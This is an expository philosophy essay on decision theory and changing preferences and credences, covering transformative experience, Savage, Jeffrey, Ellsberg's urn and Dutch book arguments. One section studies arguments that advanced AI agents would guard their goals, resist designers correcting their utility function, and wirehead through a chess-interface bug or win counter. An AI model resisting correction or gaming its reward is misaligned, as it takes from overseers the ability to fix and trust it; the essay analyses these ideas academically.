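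Pettigrew's reply to Paul seems right, although the statistics may be a poor guide for someone who differs from most parents. He also points out that Paul's argument affects only versions of decision theory that say an agent should reason from utilities to a choice. If utilities just summarize a person's preferences, the person needs to know only which option they prefer. And if the theory is only a standard for judging choices, a person can meet it without knowing their utilities.

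McQueen thinks Paul has identified a real problem, but he thinks her solution gives too much importance to what experiences are like. He imagines Julia, a doctor in a small English town deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. On Paul's account, Julia could go because she wants to discover how it would change her. McQueen thinks Julia should also consider her practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles she endorses. If she is committed to treating the people who most need a doctor, she has a reason to go even if she can't imagine what working there would be like. She can also explain this reason to the people her decision affects.

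People often decide this way, and it doesn't require them to predict their future utilities. But Julia's present commitments can guide her only if she has already decided to rely on them, and her time in Syria might make her abandon them. McQueen's approach therefore gives the present self a lot of weight, which seems easier to defend for a moral commitment than for a liking for travel.

### When risk is part of the value

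Pettigrew needs numerical utilities for each self, which he gets from choices between gambles and certain outcomes, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, as in the umbrella example. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) argues that this method gives the wrong answer for some of the choices Pettigrew wants to explain.

The method assumes that chances matter only as a means of getting outcomes. Randell's counterexample is mountaineering, which climbers value partly because it is dangerous. A climb without the danger would be a different experience. She argues that changing one's values can be similar. A new teacher whose colleagues are jaded risks becoming jaded herself. If she stays committed to her pupils, she may be proud of it partly because she could have failed.

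The method is meant to measure how much she values this outcome by having her compare gambles to a guarantee of staying committed. But a guarantee would remove the risk she had to overcome and leave her less to be proud of, so the method would measure the value of a different experience.

The error can also distort the measured value of other outcomes. Suppose that being a committed teacher is worth 10 to her, being a jaded one is worth 0, and an office job is worth 7. If she valued chances only as a means to outcomes, she would be indifferent between the office job and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of being a committed teacher and a 0.3 chance of being a jaded one. If facing the risk is worth 1 to her, she will be indifferent when the chance of being a committed teacher is 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 + 1 is 7. The method would then record the office job as worth only 6.

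Defending the method by including the risk in the description of the outcome, such as "staying committed despite a 40% chance of becoming jaded", would lead to a contradiction. The method needs the agent to consider getting this outcome for certain and in gambles with other odds, which would contradict the 40% chance in the description.

Randell's objection applies only to people who value the risk, so it doesn't affect someone who would gladly have a guarantee of liking parenthood. Pettigrew treats the method as a fallible way of measuring the strength of desires, not as a definition of it. He notes that a stronger desire also tends to produce more hope beforehand and more disappointment if it isn't satisfied. Hope and disappointment are evidence that the teacher's desires have a strength even where gambles mismeasure it, but they are too rough to show whether a weight of 0.6 on her present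 self is enough to decide the matter.

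## Would a rational agent keep its own preferences fixed?

The graduate who loved travel at twenty-five knew that her preferences would change and had to plan around it. Some writers on AI argue that a capable enough agent would instead stop its preferences from changing. If they are right, anyone applying expected-utility theory to such an agent can derive that its preferences are stable rather than assume it.

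### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
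2. Some of these actions would change its own software, including whatever part represents its goals.
3. A change in its goals would affect everything it did afterwards.
4. The system judges that future by its present goals, and by those goals it would nearly always be worse.
5. The system therefore avoids such changes and guards against them.

In one of his examples, a malicious outsider gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against what it used to want. Less hostile changes also interfere with an agent's current goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes a chess robot resisting an attempt to make it enjoy checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

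Omohundro also expected AI systems to become expected-utility maximisers. He argued that competitors push a system to fix only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, but a system that could rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it if that took few enough resources. This argument relies on the coherence arguments, so it has the same problems. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a good memory might find no weakness to remove.

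Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. It is more likely to act in the future to achieve its present final goals if it still has them. The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which a sensible agent will revise whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals.

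Bostrom thinks that for software, the reason to keep final goals fixed may be more basic than the reason to survive. A program that can copy itself and move between machines may have little use for any particular body or set of memories. He suggests that it might be better to distinguish such programs by their final goals than by their bodies or personalities. By that standard, a program whose final goals changed would in an important sense not have survived.

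### What it would take to buy an agent's goals

Suppose an agent values only saved books, each with a utility of 1. Left alone, it will save 10 books. Someone proposes altering it to value only paintings, after which it would save 12 paintings and, incidentally, 2 books.

| Option | Books saved | Paintings saved | Present utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the change | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accept the change | 2 | 12 | 2 |
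| Accept in return for 9 extra books | 11 | 12 | 11 |

The agent refuses the change because it would result in 2 books being saved instead of 10, and its present utility function gives the 12 paintings no value. If the other party offers to save 9 more books in return, the agent accepts, because 11 books would then be saved instead of 10. It would be indifferent to an offer of 8 more books and would accept any higher offer.

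The other party might not keep the bargain. If the probability of receiving the 9 books is p, accepting is worth 2 + 9p, which is more than 10 only if p is above 8/9. Once altered, the agent won't care about enforcing the deal, so it would be wise to ask for the books before it is altered.

Protecting a utility function also takes resources. Suppose a book-loving agent has a 5% chance of developing a fault that would make it love paintings instead, and preventing this would mean giving up one book. The fault would leave it with 8 fewer books, so the expected loss is 0.4 of a book. That is less than the one book needed for prevention, so the agent should not prevent the fault. Prevention becomes worthwhile when the chance of the fault is above one in eight.

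An agent has reason to protect its goals because doing so usually helps achieve them. By the same reasoning, it should accept a change to its goals in exchange for something else, or leave them unprotected, when that would achieve them better. This is consistent with Bostrom's wording, since an agent can have a reason to protect its goals and a stronger reason not to.

Omohundro discusses three exceptions, and considers the first two unlikely in practice. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards it for storing a function with the value zero. It might delete part of a very large function to free up memory, if it didn't expect to need that part. Or it might make itself value revenge, and let others see this, to deter them from attacking it. Bostrom's list is similar but gives more weight to other agents, who may refuse to deal with an agent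 whose goals they distrust, or may simply have preferences about those goals.

The exceptions become less rare the more an agent has to deal with others who can inspect its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. For instance, if it came to hate giving in to threats more than anything a blackmailer could do, and could prove it, a blackmailer would have nothing to gain by threatening it. This works only if others can observe at least part of the function, since otherwise the agent would bear the disadvantages of the change without getting the benefit.

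People don't seem to guard their goals very closely. Bostrom suggests that this is often because we don't know exactly what our goals are. But he also describes someone who doesn't particularly like children and decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They might already want to become someone who cares that way, or they might want the life of a parent and accept the change as part of it. Both explanations are compatible with expected utility, even though the parent's preferences change.

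### Which utility function judges the future?

The agent that loves books refuses the change because it judges what will happen afterward by its present utility function. Omohundro's fourth step relies on the assumption that every agent does this. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing three kinds of agent mathematically.

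In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step. It chooses an action in the world, and it chooses either the utility function or the policy it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. Each utility function gives the history so far a number between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum:

u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

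Here h₁ is the history up to the end of the first step, h₂ up to the end of the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The three agents differ in which function they use for u and in whether they account for how a change would affect their own later actions.

- A hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it will have after that step's change.
- An ignorant agent scores every step with its current function, and predicts its later actions as if its policy would stay the same.
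- A realistic agent also uses its current function throughout, but it correctly predicts that a changed agent will act differently.

If we treat a book and a painting as equal units, the three agents would assess the offer without the extra books like this:

| Agent | Score for refusing | Score for accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 12 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
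| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Refuses |

Only the hedonistic agent compares numbers from two different functions, so only it needs them on a common scale. An agent that averaged its present and future utilities, as Pettigrew recommends, would accept if it weighted its present function below 0.2.

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of agent. The hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. With γ at 0.9, it would get 10 whatever happened in the world.

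In one thought experiment, a program plays chess by submitting its moves as text and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A hedonistic agent that discovered the bug would use it and lose interest in chess. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, though it might equally not mind being switched off.

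The ignorant agent gives the same score to changing itself and to staying as it is, because it doesn't notice that the change will affect what it does. So it might alter or damage itself by accident, like a robot on Mars that drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it adopts later will also choose actions that are optimal by that function. It may rewrite itself to run faster, for example, but it won't use the chess bug to guarantee itself a score of 1, because it would then play worse chess. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only when the change strictly improves their expected value. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

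### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about realistic agents is consistent with the sale of the agent's goals for 9 books, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what happens in the world depends on the agent's actions there and not on the changes it makes to itself. So no one in their model can reward or punish the agent for its choice of utility function. They also assume that the utility functions take no account of such changes. These assumptions exclude bribes, deterrence and preferences about one's own preferences, which are most of the known exceptions.

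The paper acknowledges that, almost by definition, realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorem shows that this remains true when they can rewrite themselves at every step, but not that an intelligent agent will be realistic. The model also leaves out the possibility that a realistic agent doesn't know which of its actions would change it.

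The constant discount factor matters too. On day 0, Strotz's impatient agent prefers to wait for the larger reward, but later she won't, so she would have good reason to rewrite herself on day 0 if she could. To preserve her ranking of the two rewards, she would have to change the discounting formula that produced it. A realistic agent with a constant discount factor never faces this conflict.

An agent can also keep its utility function and still behave badly. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility increases with the number in the register, it can raise that number without playing, while leaving its utility function unchanged. It would have no reason to do this if its utility depended on winning actual games. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake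 in its original utility function.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires even this much. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing those ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his end, however bad that end is.

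Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument to apply to agents with almost any final goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. But according to Southan and colleagues, an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. No one had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so she never failed to take a means that her goals required.

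According to what Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, Ronya acted irrationally on Monday, when she still had the goal and did something that would prevent her from achieving it. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure it will later lack the means to its end. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

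In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic responds with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic argues that an agent is means-irrational because it doesn't take the necessary means, not because it later fails to achieve its goal. When Marian decides whether to press the button, she wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it, so she is irrational at that moment if she doesn't press it.

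The critic is right about an agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes such as blue walls. Suppose Marian gives a blue wall a utility of 1 and an unfinished wall a utility of 0. Throwing away her only brush and letting her goal lapse would both lead to an unfinished wall. Both therefore have an expected utility of 0, and her utility function provides no basis for treating them differently.

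She could treat them differently if her goal was to have a blue wall for as long as she wanted one. Many ordinary goals are conditional in this way, like the wish for a particular dessert on Friday. Southan says in the discussion that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent no longer has that goal. This is true for an agent with conditional goals, but it follows from what the agent values, not from the nature of means-rationality.

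Other commenters suspected that the objection works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions would each produce 10 paperclips now, but one would also turn a paperclip maker into a cake maker. An agent that considers only the next step has no reason to prefer either action, while one that cares about its lifetime total of paperclips should reject the action that creates the cake maker. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness. It concerns what rationality forbids and doesn't predict what any agent will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

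One commenter argued instead that we are likely to build agents that judge the whole future by their present values, because people are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be too. Southan found this plausible but noted that it relies on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might like, since they wanted a conclusion about superintelligent agents of nearly any kind. By then the two sides disagreed about little that matters for prediction. Whether an agent will protect its preferences depends on how it values the future, and an observer has to find that out for each kind of agent, just as they would have to find out whether its preferences were stable.

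### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even an agent determined to keep its utility function may find that it no longer knows how to apply it. The agent has to describe outcomes using its own picture of the world, or ontology. Bostrom notes that an agent that changes its ontology may have to translate its goals into the new one, citing a 2011 paper in which Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis.

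Suppose the agent that loves books comes from a world where every book is a unique manuscript. Its utility function gives 1 for each book saved. It then learns about printing and has to distinguish physical volumes from the texts they contain. During a fire, it can save either 10 volumes with only 4 different texts or 7 volumes with 7 different texts.

| Translation of "book" | Save the 10 volumes | Save the 7 volumes |
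|---|---|---|
| A physical volume | 10 | 7 |
| A distinct text | 4 | 7 |

The two translations give opposite advice, but they agree about every situation the agent could previously describe, because in those situations saving a manuscript always saved one volume and one text. The old utility function therefore can't rank one translation above the other. The argument for goal preservation is a reason to reject changes that score badly under that function, but both translations score equally well, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

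A more drastic case would be a robot that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and wants as few blue cells as possible. If it learns that the world is made of particles, and that colour depends partly on who is looking, nothing in its new description exactly matches a blue cell. It might try to reduce blue light, blue paint or the experience of seeing blue.

De Blanc considered an agent that adopts a more accurate ontology while its utility function is still defined on the old one, and proposed a method for translating the function to the new ontology. He offered the method as a starting point. Any such method must use something besides the original utilities, such as similarities in how the two ontologies represent the world.

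After an ontological crisis, comparing an agent's earlier and later rankings also can't show whether its preferences have changed. Before the agent that loves books learned about printing, it could not have described the choice between 10 volumes and 7, so it had no ranking of those options. If it now saves the 7, its earlier rankings can't show whether it has kept its old preference or acquired a new one.

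## Where do an agent's probabilities come from, and must they persist?

An agent that has kept its utility function still needs credences to use it. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) sets out the best-known way to derive both from preferences.

### How Savage derives beliefs from preferences

Savage starts with states of the world, outcomes and acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home results in a soaking if it rains and a dry walk with free hands if it doesn't.

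Suppose the walker can have either a ticket that pays $100 if it rains or one that pays $100 if it stays dry, and prefers the second. He presumably thinks dry weather is more likely. By Savage's definition, an agent considers one event more likely than another if it would rather stake a prize on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the difficulty that someone with no preferences among outcomes would be indifferent between all such tickets, but might still think rain unlikely. Savage's axioms exclude such people.

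These comparisons can also yield numbers. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin three times, and the walker is indifferent between betting on any of the eight possible sequences of heads and tails. His credence in each sequence is then 1/8. If he would rather bet on rain than on either of two sequences coming up, but would rather bet on any of three coming up than on rain, his credence in rain is between 1/4 and 3/8. More tosses would narrow the range.

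Savage has six axioms. One requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive, and two technical ones require that the agent is not indifferent between everything and that states can be divided as finely as the coin tosses divide them. The other three do most of the work:

- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, their ranking depends only on the other states.
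- State neutrality: the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state occurs.
- Prize independence: if the agent would rather stake $100 on dry weather than on rain, it would rather stake $10 on dry weather too.

According to Savage's theorem, preferences that satisfy all six of his postulates determine exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its scale and zero point.

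Savage's axioms require preferences about impossible acts. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so state neutrality (the assumption that an outcome is equally good in every state) is plausible only if the outcome is "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. It is hard to see why a rational agent should have a preference about an act nobody could perform.

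### Jeffrey's alternative

The sure-thing principle also causes trouble when an act affects which state occurs. Suppose a smoker assigns these utilities:

| Option | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 12 | 4 |
| Quit | 10 | 2 |

Smoking is better by 2 in both columns, but she shouldn't conclude that it is better overall, because quitting makes a long life more likely. Savage would describe the states differently, for example by how her body would react to smoking. The theorist then must know which states she believes are independent of her choice before deriving any of her beliefs.

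Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, doesn't separate acts, states and outcomes. Each is a proposition, and the agent can have both a credence in a proposition and a desire for it to be true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

If the smoker's credence in a long life is 0.5 given that she smokes and 0.8 given that she quits, the expected utility of smoking is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 and that of quitting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so she should quit. Jeffrey's agent never has to rank impossible acts, but it does have credences about its own choices, which Levi thought made no sense. Causal decision theorists also object that Jeffrey's formula would count the shorter life against smoking even if smoking were only a symptom of a gene that shortens life.

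In Jeffrey's theory, we can also infer less about an agent's beliefs from her preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem, which allows two probability functions to fit the same preferences while differing on which of two events is more likely. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in rain, with desirability −3, and 0.6 in dry weather, with desirability 2. We can multiply each proposition's credence by (1 − 0.2 × its desirability) and divide its desirability by the same factor. Her credence is then higher in rain (0.64) than in dry weather (0.36), but her preferences stay the same as long as nothing she considers has a desirability of 5 or more.

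Economists who want to derive beliefs from choices find it unwelcome that reasonable conditions on preferences don't settle what someone believes. The philosopher James Joyce thinks such conditions shouldn't be enough to settle it, and he would add conditions on beliefs themselves.

### Two beliefs behind the same bets

Savage's own result is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the walker is indifferent between $100 if it rains and $100 if it doesn't. At least two explanations fit:

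| | Credence in rain | Value of $100 in rain | Value of $100 in dry weather | Either bet's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money is worth the same in any weather | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Money is worth three times as much in rain | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

State neutrality doesn't exclude the second explanation, because it only requires the walker to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and tripling all the utilities in rain leaves that order unchanged. Savage's theorem yields a credence of 0.5 only because it requires the utility function to give $100 the same value in all weather. If the theorist used umbrellas as prizes instead of dollars, the same method might yield a different "unique" credence. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives axioms that allow utility to depend on events, and the resulting probabilities are not unique.

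More bets can't show which explanation is right, because any change in the credences can be offset by an opposite change in the utilities. Observing the walker's choices after he learns more about the weather won't help either, since both explanations still predict the same choices. The theorist needs other evidence, such as whether the walker would rather have $100 on a wet day or $100 on a dry one. The walker can't choose the weather, so this preference is hypothetical and no actual choice could reveal it.

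On the psychological reading of the theory, one of the explanations is true and the other false. Which one is true matters to a friend who asks the walker how likely rain is, and to anyone who wants to combine several people's beliefs. For a theorist who treats credences as a summary of choices, there is no fact about which explanation is true.

### Ellsberg's urn

Some preferences don't fit any probability function. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV, on the color of a ball drawn at random.

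| Bet | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference means that P(red) > P(black). The second means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). These can't both be true, however much they value $100. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays nothing on both I and II and $100 on both III and IV, so it shouldn't affect which bet they prefer in either pair.

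*Decision under Uncertainty* (2019) describes how philosophers disagree about these preferences. A Bayesian, who thinks a rational agent has a single set of probabilities, must call them irrational. But people know how many balls are red and don't know how many are black, which seems to be a reason to prefer betting on red. Halpern (2006), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, makes a similar point about coins. It seems natural to assign 1/2 to heads both for a coin you know to be fair and for one you know nothing about, even though you know much more about the first.

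One defence of the preferences keeps a single set of probabilities. The online discussion *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* observes that whoever offers a bet may want you to lose. Suppose you think that if you bet on black alone, you will probably find only 20 black balls, and that if you bet on red or yellow, you will find only 20 yellow ones. Your chances of winning are then 30 in 90 for red, 20 in 90 for black, 50 in 90 for red or yellow, and 60 in 90 for black or yellow, so you should choose as Ellsberg expected. This might explain some people's caution, but not the preferences of someone who is sure nobody has rigged the urn.

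### Using a set of probabilities

Another response is to represent the agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, and black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns against replacing such a set with the lowest and highest probability of each event. Black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but those ranges don't show that the two probabilities always add up to 2/3.

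An agent with a set of probability functions needs a rule for choosing between options. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every function in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, bets I to IV score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as people commonly do.

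Under a more permissive rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better according to every function in the set. This agent has no preference between I and II, because black is more likely than red on some functions but not on others. Like the woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo, she has a gap in her preferences and may choose either option, but her gap comes from her beliefs.

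### Trouble with later choices

Now suppose a maxmin agent holds bet IV and will be told, before the bet is settled, whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she can swap her remaining bet on black for one on red. When she learns that it isn't yellow, she updates every function in her set. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3, so red has the higher minimum and she swaps.

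But a plan to hold IV and then swap pays $100 for red or yellow, which is just bet III. At the start she valued III at 1/3 and IV at 2/3, so if she values money in proportion to its amount, she would pay up to about $33 not to be told. An agent with a single probability for each event never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind. Like Strotz's impatient agent, the maxmin agent wants to stop her later self from choosing freely, but here news changes her mind.

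The philosopher Adam Elga used a simpler case to argue that rational credences must be sharp. Someone offers Sally two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. An agent with a sharp credence p in H always takes at least one of them, because A is favourable when p is below 0.6 and B is favourable when p is above 0.4.

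Suppose Sally's set of credences in H runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Each bet on its own has a lowest expected value of −$5, so if she considers each offer separately, she refuses both and misses the certain $5 gain from taking both. If she looks ahead, she sees that once she holds A, she would accept B because it turns a risky position into a certain gain. She therefore accepts A as well.

Elga thinks this doesn't rescue her, because she would then take B only if she already held A, even though her opinion of H and her desire for money are the same either way. This isn't obviously a mistake. Buying a house gives someone a reason to buy insurance that she lacked before, and for a maxmin agent B does insure A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also replies that Elga has not established all he claims.

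The problem with changing plans is harder to answer, and it matters for how economists use these models. Nehring (2016) discusses how hard it is to give a convincing account of rational choice over time for people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Economists could avoid the difficulty by treating Ellsberg's preferences as an ordinary human error, but Nehring asks why they would then assume that people are so rational in every other part of the model.

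### Small worlds and unforeseen outcomes

Even an agent with sharp credences can have them only about possibilities it has considered. Savage compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose a policy for their entire life before making even a small decision, such as whether to pick up an umbrella. Savage thought that was absurd, and proposed applying his theory to small worlds, which are descriptions of the world that leave out most distinctions.

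The outcomes of a small world are themselves uncertain prospects when described more fully. "A soaking", for example, might lead to a hot bath or to pneumonia. Savage noticed that a small world can therefore satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. The walker who was indifferent between getting $100 if it rains and getting $100 if it stays dry may value money more in rain, because he would need a taxi. In a small world with "$100" as an outcome, his credence in rain comes out as 0.5, but in a larger one that includes the taxi it could be 0.25. Savage thought such cases were unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but acknowledged that he had no usable test for detecting them.

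An agent can choose to simplify only if it knows what it is leaving out. A walker who has never heard of hail can't assign it a credence or rank acts by their results in a hailstorm. He could keep some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but he would also need a utility for it, and it is unclear how he could arrive at one.

When the walker does hear of hail, he can't use the usual rule for learning, because he has no earlier credence in hail to start from. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that an agent in this position keep the ratios between its old credences. If the walker had 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather, and now gives hail 0.1, rain falls to 0.27 and dry weather to 0.63. This makes sense if hail is a new possibility that his old categories didn't cover. If he would have counted a hailstorm as rain, he should leave dry weather at 0.7 and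 divide the 0.3 between rain and hail. Like the agent that learned about printing, he has to decide how his old categories fit the new ones, and he can't work that out from his old credences.

### What conditionalization keeps fixed

Most learning is less dramatic. Suppose a gardener has a credence of 0.5 that the sky will be clear tonight. Her credence in frost is 0.6 given a clear sky and 0.2 given cloud, so it is 0.4 overall. If she learns that the sky will be clear and nothing else, conditionalization requires her new credence in frost to be 0.6.

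Her credence in frost has changed, but her credence in frost given a clear sky is still 0.6. Conditionalization requires this conditional credence to persist, and it explains changes in her other opinions by what she has learned. Similarly, a person who always prefers green shirts at weekends has a stable preference, even though she changes her shirt.

Jeffrey extended the rule to uncertain evidence. If the gardener glimpses the sky at dusk and becomes 80% confident that it is clear, her credence in frost becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. The two conditional credences again do not change.

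### A Dutch book at one time

The best-known argument for conditionalization extends an older one about credences at a single moment. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.8 in dry weather. He regards 30 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 80 cents as fair for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms. Two later results showed that a bookmaker can't do this to someone whose credences satisfy the axioms, at least with a finite number of bets.

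The walker might never meet a bookmaker, and could refuse to bet if he did. A friendly bookmaker could reverse the bets and guarantee him 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore favours treating the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. A pair of tickets that pays $1 in total is worth $1, but his credences lead him to value it at $1.10, so he evaluates the same thing in two incompatible ways whether or not he bets.

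### A Dutch book over time

David Lewis devised the version for changing credences, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose the gardener plans to hold a credence of only 0.5 in frost if she learns that the sky is clear, although her present credence in frost given a clear sky is 0.6. A bookmaker who knows her plan proceeds as follows:

1. He sells her, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if there is frost. If the sky isn't clear, he calls off the bet and refunds her money.
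2. He sells her, for 5 cents, a side bet that pays 10 cents if the sky is clear.
3. If the sky is clear, he buys back the bet on frost for 50 cents, which she now considers a fair price.

| | Clear sky | Cloudy sky |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on frost | Buys at 60, sells at 50: −10 cents | Called off: 0 |
| Side bet | Wins 10, less the 5 she paid: +5 cents | −5 cents |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

Each price is fair by her credences when she accepts it, yet she loses 5 cents in either case. In general, the loss on a $1 bet is her credence in the evidence times the gap between her conditional credence and her planned credence, here 0.5 × 0.1. If she planned to move to 0.7, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

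To guarantee a profit, the bookmaker has to know the gardener's plan before he sells the first bet. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that if she simply ends up at 0.5 after seeing the sky, without a plan, nobody can guarantee that she loses money. The bookmaker wouldn't have known beforehand whether to buy or sell. The argument is therefore a reason not to adopt a rule other than conditionalization, but it doesn't show that anyone must adopt a rule, or must follow the one they adopted.

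The bookmaker also has to know what the agent might learn. Dmitri Gallow has shown that even someone who conditionalizes can face a sure loss when the things she might learn overlap. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the left, middle or right drawer. A friend who knows where it is will truthfully tell her either that it isn't in the left drawer or that it isn't in the right one. Her credence that it's in the middle drawer is 1/3, and conditionalizing on either remark raises it to 1/2. The bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on the middle drawer from her for 33 cents before the friend speaks and sell it back to her for 50 cents afterwards.

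She can avoid this by conditionalizing on the fact that her friend chose to make that remark. If the key is in the middle drawer, he was just as likely to make the other remark, so her credence should stay at 1/3. This is a good answer when she knows how her evidence reaches her, but people often don't know that.

Another argument for conditionalization involves no bets. Suppose we penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, with frost counting as 1 and no frost as 0. Given a clear sky, the gardener now expects a credence of 0.5 to incur a penalty of 0.25, and a credence of 0.6 to incur 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. She therefore expects to be more accurate if she plans to hold 0.6 when the sky is clear. Like Lewis's argument, this one concerns her plan.

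### Should you trust your future opinions?

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about the opinions one expects to have, which he called Reflection. It requires that your credence in a claim, given that you will later have credence r in it, be r now:

P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r

If you are sure that tomorrow your credence in frost will be either 0.9 or 0.5, and think these equally likely, your credence today should be 0.7. That is reasonable if you expect to learn something and respond to it well. Van Fraassen supported this principle, called Reflection, with a diachronic Dutch book much like Lewis's.

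David Christensen objected to Reflection with the case of a man who has just taken a drug called LSQ and knows that within an hour it will convince him that he can fly, though he won't be able to. Reflection would require him to be confident now that he can fly, on the supposition that he will later think so. In a less exotic counterexample from Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), someone expects that drinking will make him confident of his driving, and he is right to discount that opinion while sober. In another, from William Talbott, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night, but knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will give it only a 10% chance, as she would for any other evening.

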